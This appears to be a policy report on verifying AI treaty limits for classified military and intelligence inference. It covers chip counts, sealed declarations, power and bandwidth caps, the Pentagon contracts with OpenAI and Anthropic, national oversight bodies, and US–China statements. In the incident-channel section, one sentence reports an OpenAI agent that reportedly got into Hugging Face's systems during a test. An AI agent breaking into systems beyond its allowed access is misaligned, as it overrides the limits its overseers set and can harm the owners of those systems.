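In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the strongest verification system for each of the three main types of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, and that these systems grew out of weaker ones. He argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems for AI would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data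 centre.

Baker's argument covers only training on thousands of specialised chips and depends on new methods for checking chips without exposing their owners' data. It is less convincing for classified inference, which may need only 16 chips. The comparison with missile bases is also imperfect, because both superpowers had nuclear submarines that could survive an attack on their disclosed bases, while an agency with one AI site has no backup.

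### Which limits the precedents support

**A ceiling on chips** is the limit best suited to the methods used for missiles. A shared database, permanent identifiers, notices of movement and a yearly quota of visits would all work at the example site, and none of them would require inspectors to see a prompt. Chips are harder to account for, however, because the site alone has 14 times as many as the number of deployed missiles and bombers New START allowed each side, and a chip is far easier to hide than a missile. Inspectors could confirm the declared chips, but to find hidden ones the treaty would need something like the challenge inspection, which has a poor record.

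**A ceiling on computation per period** would work only in a changed form. Negotiators could copy START I's fixed counts by assuming that every chip runs at full speed all month. The verifier would then need no usage logs, but the example site would be counted as using 7.2 million chip-hours when it used 2 million, an even larger overstatement than the one in the 2009 warhead data. In practice, this would limit the number of chips. The alternative is to leave a meter on site between visits, as the IAEA leaves cameras and seals at civilian nuclear plants. A permanent presence also has a military precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate. But they were looking for objects several metres long and did not need to connect anything to the factory's equipment.

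Inspectors could use an information barrier to check models against **a list of approved models**, because the question "do these weights match an approved fingerprint?" has a yes-or-no answer, like the questions about plutonium. A match during a visit would show only what was loaded at that moment, and the owner could change the model minutes after the inspectors left. To cover the weeks between visits, the parties would need the recorded hashes and replay that Cankaya and colleagues propose. The device would also be much harder to trust than a plutonium detector, because an H100 has about 80 billion transistors, which nobody can check under a microscope. The replay room described earlier relies on three sets of computers with different owners for this reason.

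These cases help least with **a ban on certain uses**. The plutonium barrier worked because physicists could agree beforehand on a ratio and a mass. No similar number separates an analyst who is studying a rival's software to defend against it from one who is preparing an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans substances according to their purpose, and its inspectors judge purpose from equipment, quantities, paperwork and chemical traces. But at the example site, the two analysts would differ only in their prompts.

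## Declarations and physical limits that leave the workload secret

A government that won't let anyone examine its prompts could still declare how much AI computing it has, or let other states put physical limits on the equipment. These measures can restrict how much work a classified site does, but they cannot show what the work is. They need far less access than tapping network cables or replaying prompts.

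### A national total for exempt systems

The least revealing declaration would be a single number for the whole country. Once a year, a government would report the total computing it had exempted from an inference limit, in H100-equivalents or megawatts. It would not list individual sites, so the 10,000-chip example site would be counted only as part of the total.

Other states could check the declared number only roughly, by comparing it with the supply of chips. Suppose a country has acquired 10 million H100-equivalents, its civilian register lists 9.6 million, and it declares 300,000 as exempt. That leaves 100,000 unaccounted for. If the supply estimate could be wrong by 1% in either direction, the true figure is between zero and 200,000. Harack and colleagues expect states to know roughly what others are investing in chips and power without any cooperation, so a government would run a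 serious risk of exposure if it hid a million chips, though it might hide 20 sites like the example without being detected.

A yearly figure also goes out of date. The parties could require notice whenever exempt capacity had grown by more than 10% since the last notice. If they measured growth each quarter instead, a government could add 9% every quarter and nearly double its capacity in two years without giving notice. A notice also alerts rivals to a military build-up. Delaying the notice by several months would protect the government but give other states less warning.

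Even declaring only a national total carries some risk, because a large number may prompt a rival to build more of its own systems and a small one may reveal weakness. A government could reduce this risk by declaring a range, such as 250,000 to 500,000, or by confirming only that its total is below an agreed ceiling. A national total is still much less dangerous than a register of sites because it doesn't reveal where to attack.

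### Sealed declarations

A government can also write down the details now and reveal them only if a dispute arises. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explores this idea for states reluctant to declare their warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presents a version designed for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, which North Korea could see as a list of targets.

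The method relies on a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that operators use to check model weights. For the example site, the government might write this entry:

*Site 7; 10,000 H100-equivalents; [a long random number]*

The government computes the hash of the entry and gives its rival only the hash. If a dispute arises later, the government shows the entry, and the rival computes the hash again and checks that it matches the original exactly. If the government has changed a figure from 10,000 to 8,000, the hash will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry that gives the original hash.

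Without the random number, a rival who knew the format could try every chip count from 1 to 100,000 on a laptop in about a second and see which one matched. Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, supplied by the other side, to prove that the government did not write the entry before a certain date.

They also arrange the hashes in a tree, so that the government can reveal one entry without revealing the rest. With four sites, the government hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes those two results together into a single top hash. It hands over only the top hash at the start. To reveal site 4, it supplies that entry, the hash of site 3, and the joint hash of sites 1 and 2. The rival can then recompute the top hash without learning anything about the other three sites.

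In the North Korean version, every point on a map grid has its own entry, even if nothing is there. That makes 151,200 entries for an expected 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected a building, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would open that one entry. If the entry listed a site, the parties would plan an inspection for later. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to admit inspectors at once to show that nothing prohibited was going on. An AI treaty could use the same procedure, but it would have to limit how many entries a country could ask to have opened. Otherwise, a rival could name one location after another until it had found every site.

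A sealed declaration proves that a government has not changed its entries, but not that they were true. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to check the entries, and each one found accurate would increase confidence in those still sealed. If inspectors never enter exempt sites, the main benefit is deterrence, because a government could not claim to have declared an omitted site if a satellite or a defector later revealed it. The design also assumes that the government agrees not to move items between sites. The government could renew its declaration at intervals, with each version tied to the last, but an AI system in a shipping container might move several times between renewals.

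### A ceiling on exempt capacity

A declared total becomes a limit if the parties agree on a maximum. The maximum would restrict how much commercial work governments could relabel as national security work, because a ministry that took over a company's project would have to stop some of its own work. However, agencies with idle chips could still take on more work. The example site could run 3.6 times its normal amount of inference without adding a chip.

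Better hardware would gradually loosen a ceiling set in megawatts. Epoch AI's projections for the Nebraska data centre imply that by 2028 the same electricity will support about 2.7 times as many H100-equivalents. A ceiling set in H100-equivalents would account for faster chips but not for better software. It would also measure only arithmetic, but inference speed depends on memory too, so chips designed for inference could produce more than their rating suggests. The parties would have to revise the ceiling regularly, and each time they would have to negotiate again over military strength.

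Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that states monitor, and possibly limit, computing for military AI only, which would reverse the usual exemption. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but write in their own names. They argue that a military-only limit would largely avoid the disputes about innovation, privacy and economic competition that limits on AI in general raise.

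Fujimoto and Benz's case depends on the hypothesis that extra computing increases specific risks more reliably in military applications than in AI generally. They have not tested it, and they call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. They also describe the monitoring system only in outline. A verifier would first have to know which chips serve the armed forces, and classified programmes hide that information. Because Fujimoto and Benz define military AI by the institution that develops, operates or uses it, the limit might not cover a civilian intelligence agency. They concede that getting every major military power to be more open about these systems currently seems an insurmountable hurdle.

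### Counting chips at the gate

Inspectors could enforce a ceiling at a known site without working inside it. In the simplest method that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors count the chips once and then install cameras to confirm that none leave. Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include tamper-proof cameras. But a camera in a classified computer hall would record much more than chips, so an agency would probably prefer a count at the gate.

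The inspectors would stay outside the building, as the Americans did at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. They would open every delivery that could hold AI chips, record the type and serial number of each chip, and check departures the same way. At an existing site, they would need a starting count of chips from one supervised visit or from purchase records. At a new site, such as those planned under AI Arsenal, they could begin before the first chips arrived and might never have to go inside.

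Chips are much easier than missiles to smuggle past a gate. Twenty employees who each carried in one chip every working day could add about 5,000 in a year, although the servers and cooling equipment needed to run them would be harder to hide. Gate inspectors would also learn the site's location, see how fast it was expanding and perhaps recognise some of the people who worked there.

### Sealing racks that are switched off

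A seal can limit how much computation a site does without any record of how the site is used. Suppose the owner of the example site switches off half of its racks, disconnects them and lets inspectors seal the doors. The site can then supply at most 3.6 million chip-hours a month, which is enough for its normal 2 million but not for the 5 million it used before a military operation in the earlier example. The owner could break the seals in an emergency, but a rival would then learn that something was about to happen. The treaty could allow a few emergency openings and let the owner report them months later, though this would make verification somewhat less certain.

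Seals would be impractical on running racks, because technicians need to open the racks for repairs. If every chip ran constantly, the full site would have about 140 interruptions a month at the rate seen in Meta's training run, so technicians would be breaking seals nearly five times a day.

Barnett describes switching off all AI chips in front of a rival's inspectors as a last resort, because the owner loses the benefits of inference. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even where other monitoring leaves doubts, since an operator can cut power to the whole facility from one point. Sealing half the site is a compromise, but it would still leave about $150 million of chips unused.

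### Power caps

Engineers could instead limit the electricity that reaches the building, for example with a circuit breaker that trips above an agreed level. The limit would also have to cover backup generators, which classified sites normally have. Unlike a power meter, a breaker keeps no record of when the site is busy.

However, power use is an unreliable measure of computation. Kimpson and colleagues found that an Nvidia A100 chip uses between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, with simpler formats using less energy. The data also mattered: multiplying zeros took about half as much energy as multiplying the most demanding values. A cheating operator could therefore declare work that might plausibly use a lot of energy, do it in a way that uses less, and use the remaining energy for hidden work.

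Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. The figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. This upper bound may not be achievable, but they constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when they assumed that the verifier could rerun the declared work under the chip's observed operating conditions, but a power cap is supposed to avoid the need for that kind of access.

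Their results also show why negotiators should prefer chips that are off to chips that are idle. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. By their formula, that range plus an allowance for meter error could hide work equal to about a quarter of the chip's capacity. A hard cap on power has a similar weakness. Kimpson and colleagues assume that changing a chip's voltage can alter its energy use per operation by a factor of about 1.5, so halving a site's power might reduce its computation by only a quarter.

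A meter also can't identify the type of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that AI training can look like climate simulation or financial modelling. At the example site, the code-breaking computers in the next room would add to the reading.

### Slow connections between groups of chips

Limiting the connections between chips can restrict the type of work they do without anyone reading that work. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that run a model mainly need to receive questions and send answers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

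Scher and Thiergart's example uses groups of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group would send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. Running the model takes about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Because newer training methods need much less communication, they allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, to 13.1 megabytes a second, and set the limit about 100 times below that, at 125 kilobytes a second. Inference could continue, but a large training run would take about 100 times as long.

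At that speed, loading the Llama model into a group of chips would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. The fast period could be short, because a one-terabyte model would load in 20 seconds at 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors or cameras would have to check the switch's position, and the groups of chips might need shielding against hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart think states could have such a system within two years.

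In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested limits on the data rate between servers, using two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, and inference about 10 kilobytes a second. They concluded that a cap of 1 megabyte a second would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, close to the cap. A low-communication training method reduced the data exchanged from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they report that the cap was still effective.

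The test was very small, and it relied on monitoring software on the operator's own servers. A rival would have little reason to trust that software at a classified site, and its record of traffic over time could reveal when analysts were busy. A cable or switch that physically limits bandwidth needs no such record. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online post, suggests replacing the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with copper ones that carry 100 megabytes a second. The swap would be quick, but it would leave far more bandwidth than Scher and Thiergart's limit.

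The example site would have 78 groups of 128 chips, with 16 chips left over. A single group would need about three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for training, while the whole site with fast connections would need a little over a day. The agency could still adapt models to its own files, because smaller training jobs fit within one group.

Better training methods are the main threat to this approach. In simulations, the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than standard training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that lower bandwidth makes large training runs over the internet much more expensive, but judged bandwidth caps weak on their own and chip registries stronger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends combining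 network limits with limits on total computing.

A bandwidth limit also doesn't reduce inference unless the groups of GPUs are very small. A group of four H100s has 320 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a one-terabyte model, although a compressed version might fit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes restricting each group's memory and storage as well as its bandwidth. Its example is a rack of 72 GPUs with little more capacity than it needs to run a model with about 6 trillion parameters.

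### Chips built only for inference

Special hardware could make training difficult without any switches or meters. The most restrictive example is Taalas's HC1, a chip with a model built into its circuits. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, though users can make limited adjustments to the model. A verifier enforcing a list of approved models could identify the model from the type of chip, without checking what the site had loaded.

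However, changing the model means replacing the chips. Maven's users moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok within months, and a commander would probably not accept a model from 2024 for important work. A fixed model might be good enough for routine translation.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is less restrictive. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls it "inference only", but also describes how programmers can control its work in detail. A state with enough expertise might be able to adapt it for some training, so a verifier would need to test the chip's capabilities as well as have the maker's description. Efficient inference chips would also let an agency run more inference for the same money, so their number needs a cap.

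### Keeping AI away from military sites

Most of these measures would be easier to accept if states kept AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities and other computing, as Scher and Thiergart advise. Harack and colleagues also recommend distance from sensitive sites. Separation would make power caps more useful too, because a meter on a shared building cannot show how much electricity the AI chips use.

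The US Army has offered land on nine bases to commercial data centres, which would put commercial computing on military sites instead of keeping the two separate. If a treaty required inspections of those centres, foreign inspectors would have to enter military bases to check ordinary business computing. But separation also creates a risk for the owner, because a building that contains only classified AI is an obvious target. Armed forces also could not apply the separation rule to systems they take into the field.

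The measures differ widely in cost and readiness:

| Measure | What a rival learns | Main cost to the owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | Overall size and growth | Bookkeeping | Proposed for AI; the IAEA's paragraph 14 requires totals for exempt nuclear material |
| Sealed declaration | Nothing until the owner opens an entry | Software and secure storage | Proposed for nuclear weapons |
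| Count at the gate | Location and deliveries | Permanent inspectors outside | Used for missiles; proposed for chips |
| Sealed racks | Location and the timing of emergencies | Unused chips | Seals are routine at nuclear plants; proposed for chips |
| Power cap | Location, and activity if there is a meter | Electrical work and checks on generators | Parts exist; Kimpson and colleagues measured the limits of metering |
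| Bandwidth limit | Location and network layout | New switches, shielding and slower loading | Small prototype |
| Inference-only chips | Chip type and perhaps the model | Replacing chips worth over $300 million | Chips exist, but not for verification |
| Separate building | What the building is for | A new site | Recommended |

### A package for the example site

The owner of the example site would first have to decide whether keeping its location secret matters more than keeping it free from suspicion. Inspectors can't guard the gate of a site they don't know about, so if the location must stay secret, only the national total and the sealed declaration are available.

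Suppose the owner discloses the location in confidence. Inspectors make one supervised visit to count the chips and then move to the gate. The owner divides the chips into groups of 128 with slow connections between the groups, and inspectors seal half the racks. They return periodically to check the seals and switches. The site's 10,000 chips count towards a national ceiling on exempt capacity, and all other exempt sites have sealed entries.

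| A rival would know | A rival would not know |
|---|---|
| Where this site is | Where the other exempt sites are, or whether the sealed list is complete |
| That it has about 10,000 chips, half of them switched off | How busy the other 5,000 are |
| That it can use at most 3.6 million chip-hours a month | Which models it runs, or when it last changed them |
| That no fast connection joins more than 128 chips | What the analysts ask and whom they are watching |

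At DeepSeek's 2025 rate, the 5,000 active chips could run about 50,000 software agents. The rival could not tell whether those agents were translating messages or looking for weaknesses in its networks. The package therefore suits a limit on chips or total computation but provides almost no evidence about approved models or banned uses.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that checking only broad totals is not enough to prevent covert AI development or deployment. That is true of the example site if a small amount of the wrong inference could do serious harm, but it is less of a problem if rivals mainly fear being outbuilt. A government that knows the site can't run more than 5,000 chips without breaking a seal can plan its own forces on that basis, even if it assumes the worst about what those chips are doing.

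The remaining weakness is that an honest report from one building doesn't show whether 20 others are hidden. A sealed list of sites helps only if someone finds a site that is missing from it. Rivals could ask to open a few entries at random and apply the same package at those sites, but each opening would permanently expose another location. A government with 30 exempt sites that allowed three openings a year would reveal them all within ten years.

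## Assurance from national overseers, suppliers and government statements

Some people inside a country already know where its classified AI sites are and what the sites do. Suppliers deliver the models and chips, legislators approve the money, and government inspectors can demand records. If a rival trusted these people, it would have less need for inspectors of its own. But secrecy laws bind most of them, and their job is to protect their country's citizens and interests rather than to reassure another government.

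### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to run its models in the US Defense Department's classified environments. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes" and ties the restrictions to existing law and policy. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

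OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This is less convincing for a drone with a reliable data link, which could in principle take instructions from a distant data centre. OpenAI runs its own safety system, including automatic filters that look for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the department, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. It does not explain how it would update the filters, or receive their results, on a network with no internet connection.

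On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance using commercially acquired personal data. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. If the NSA owned the 10,000-chip example site, the February agreement would not cover it.

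These terms would give a rival government little reassurance. The surveillance clause protects Americans, and the contract permits foreign intelligence work. The published terms don't limit how much inference the department runs. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke it, but a rival might never learn that OpenAI had done so, or why. The company could also sign a new agreement with the NSA without announcing it.

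### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic's models reached the classified networks before OpenAI's, and Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

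The department argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations, and that a company that could alter the model might make it fail during one. Anthropic argued that its models were not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that using the Act implied the company was essential to national security, while the designation implied it was a danger. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

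The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, Lin set it aside under one of the laws and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other, a 2018 procurement law, by two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

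The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably grant the request.

The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Burke Kappler of CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading makes contracting riskier for any company that restricts the use of its product. The ruling could also complicate a treaty limiting inference.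 If the treaty required suppliers to disable a model whose user broke the rules, the department could call their ability to do so a supply chain risk, unless Congress changed the law.

### What a supplier can see, and whom it may tell

The California case produced unusually detailed evidence of what a supplier can see on a classified network. Once Anthropic had handed its model to the department or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government version, Claude Gov, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring system could not block anything. The company had no technical means of enforcing its two bans and could not directly check whether the department was respecting them.

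The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive told the department that the company had no objection to the use, but the department still gave the question as one of its reasons for the designation. Other suppliers may therefore decide not to ask how their models are used.

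OpenAI's arrangement should give it a closer view, because its filters and cleared staff work inside the system. What a supplier can observe therefore depends partly on its contract. But each supplier knows only about its own models. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on a single model a mistake and said his first priority was to have several. With several developers on the network, only the department and perhaps the cloud host would know the total amount of inference.

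Cleared staff would risk prison if they told a foreign verifier what they had learned. The verifier could not depend on company accounts instead, because American securities law excuses a company from keeping accurate books on national security matters if an agency head, acting with the president's authority, directs it in writing.

A supplier that looks independent may not be. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments around the world for decades. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, and they used weaknesses in the machines to read its customers' messages. Suppliers in third countries might be more credible, but China would be unlikely to regard a Taiwanese company as neutral. Makers of chips and memory could at least confirm how much they had shipped, though they cannot tell what their customers compute.

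A state can also do without most of these witnesses by running open-weight or home-grown models. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection, one of the companies that signed classified agreements in May, as a start-up making powerful open-source AI. An agency that runs an open model doesn't need the developer's staff or filters, and if it trained the model itself, there is no outside developer to ask. A rival could then turn only to the cloud host, if there is one, and the chip maker.

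### What legislators, inspectors and evaluators can see

Overseers inside the government can often learn more than suppliers. The table compares the main ones in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

| Overseer | Access to classified AI work | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence and armed services committees | Budgets, briefings and reports; only a few senior members hear about the most sensitive programmes | Bills, hearings and some reports, with spending details in classified annexes |
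| US inspectors general | Nearly all of their agency's records, though the defense secretary can block some inquiries | Unclassified or redacted reports |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret evidence from the agencies, some of which ministers can withhold | Reports with sensitive passages removed |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrants, records and inspections of agencies | An annual report on compliance with surveillance law |
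| The Dutch review committee, CTIVD | Direct access to the intelligence services' computer systems | Public reports with classified annexes |

None of these bodies is known to have published a count of classified AI chips or of the inference run on them. Most of them check other things. Britain's commissioner, for instance, checks how agencies hold large sets of personal data, which an agency might use to train a model. An inspector could find that an agency had no right to keep the data without having any reason to count its chips.

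Overseers also depend on the officials they oversee. One of the laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to notify congressional committees of the risk and his reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that his letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

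Government evaluators probably know the models best. Before the Defense Department approved a new version of Claude, the department's own testers and outside cloud companies tried it on prompts resembling real work and compared its behaviour with human responses, without supervision from Anthropic. Such evaluators could help enforce a list of approved models by confirming which version a department had approved, but they might not know what happened on the network after approval. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test advanced models and publish some of their results, but these mainly cover what the models can do, not how intelligence agencies use them.

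Courts tend to reveal information only when someone sues. The public would know much less about Claude Gov if Anthropic had accepted the designation instead of suing. Judges are also reluctant to interfere in wartime. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited the danger of "judicial management" of military AI purchases "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A separate American court reviews some foreign intelligence surveillance and publishes redacted opinions, but it rules on whose communications an agency may collect, not on how much computing the agency uses to read them.

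### Why oversight reassures citizens more than rivals

National oversight exists mainly to make agencies obey domestic law. An agency that ran ten times the inference a treaty allowed might not break any domestic law, unless the legislature had written the limit into it. Legislators may also want their country to stay ahead of its rivals, which would make them reluctant to expose a violation that helps it do so.

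Overseers who object may have to stay silent. In March 2013, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a public Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew from classified briefings that the answer was wrong but could not say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents. A foreign government can't expect overseers to correct a false statement for its benefit when a senator could not do so for his own voters.

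Oversight can still make cheating riskier, because more people would know about it. Suppose 40 legislators, staff members and inspectors would learn of a violation, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If only five people know, the chance is about 5%. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal without inspections needed a detection chance of about 27%, so the number of people who know could matter. However, the 1% is invented, and a government that meant to cheat would brief as few people as it could.

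This effect also favours one side. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's leadership through the Central Military Commission, and no independent legislature or court publishes reviews of their classified systems. Even if China came to trust American oversight, it could not offer the United States anything comparable.

Foreigners have accepted another country's intelligence oversight at least once. To keep commercial data flowing from Europe, the United States set up a Data Protection Review Court in 2022 to hear Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. The court does not tell complainants whether an agency has watched them. The European Commission nevertheless judged the protections adequate in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2025. But the two sides were allies, the issue was the treatment of individuals, and the Commission could withdraw its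 approval. A state that relied on a rival's overseers to limit preparations for a cyberattack might not learn that the oversight had failed until it was attacked.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Governments can also give each other assurances directly. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement. Each government did publish its own account of the summit afterwards.

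*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. Apart from the name, the two governments make nearly identical commitments to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another round of talks by or in November, and set up a channel for incidents.

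There was less agreement about human control. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's account of the September talks included Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control". Trump was resisting curbs at the time, according to *Under human control* (The Business Times, 2026). After the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

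| Meeting | In a written text | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Both governments: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | Both governments: a dialogue and an incident channel. China only: AI "always under human control" | – |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

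Trump's remark and the Chinese wording from November come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has published a definition of "human control" that the other could apply to a classified system.

Even a signed promise of human control would do little to limit inference, because it restricts how a state makes decisions rather than how much inference it runs. The owner of the example site could run 100,000 software agents and truthfully say that an analyst had approved their instructions. A rival also couldn't tell from outside whether a person had considered an AI system's recommendation or merely clicked to accept it.

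### What an incident channel could do

An incident channel is better suited to accidents than to checking compliance. A Tsinghua University paper on the US–China dialogue cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. If something similar happened across a border, the government responsible could use the channel to say that it had not ordered an attack, but the other government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

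The published commitments do not define an incident, set a deadline for replying or state whether the channel covers military and intelligence systems. China also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but gave few details. Existing lines have failed when one side did not want to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

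A channel could become more useful if the two governments later agreed to exchange declarations. The United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, which later carried New START's notices about missiles. An AI channel could similarly carry notices of growth in exempt computing capacity. It would deliver them quickly and keep a record, but it would not make them more accurate.

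Even the talks have been hard to organise. The US and China agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023 and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations at that meeting, which focused on military uses, as mismatched. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Verification talks would need people on both sides who understood chips and networks and had authority to discuss classified systems.

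### Declarations that nobody checks

Wider declarations on military AI have similar limits. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though not China or Russia. It calls for testing, training and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it is not legally binding and has no inspections. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text does not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in Spain signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

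A binding promise may not be enough either. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments suspected it, but had no treaty right to inspect the laboratories.

Unverified promises have sometimes worked. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from surface ships. President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises. Each side had its own reasons to act, including the fear that the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its warheads. Satellites and allied governments could also observe some of the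 withdrawals.

A government could make a similar announcement about classified AI, such as that it had switched off half the chips at the example site. The announcement might be true if the government wanted to save money or encourage its rival to do the same. But the rival would have no departing ships or emptied bunkers to look for, and the government could switch the chips back on within hours.
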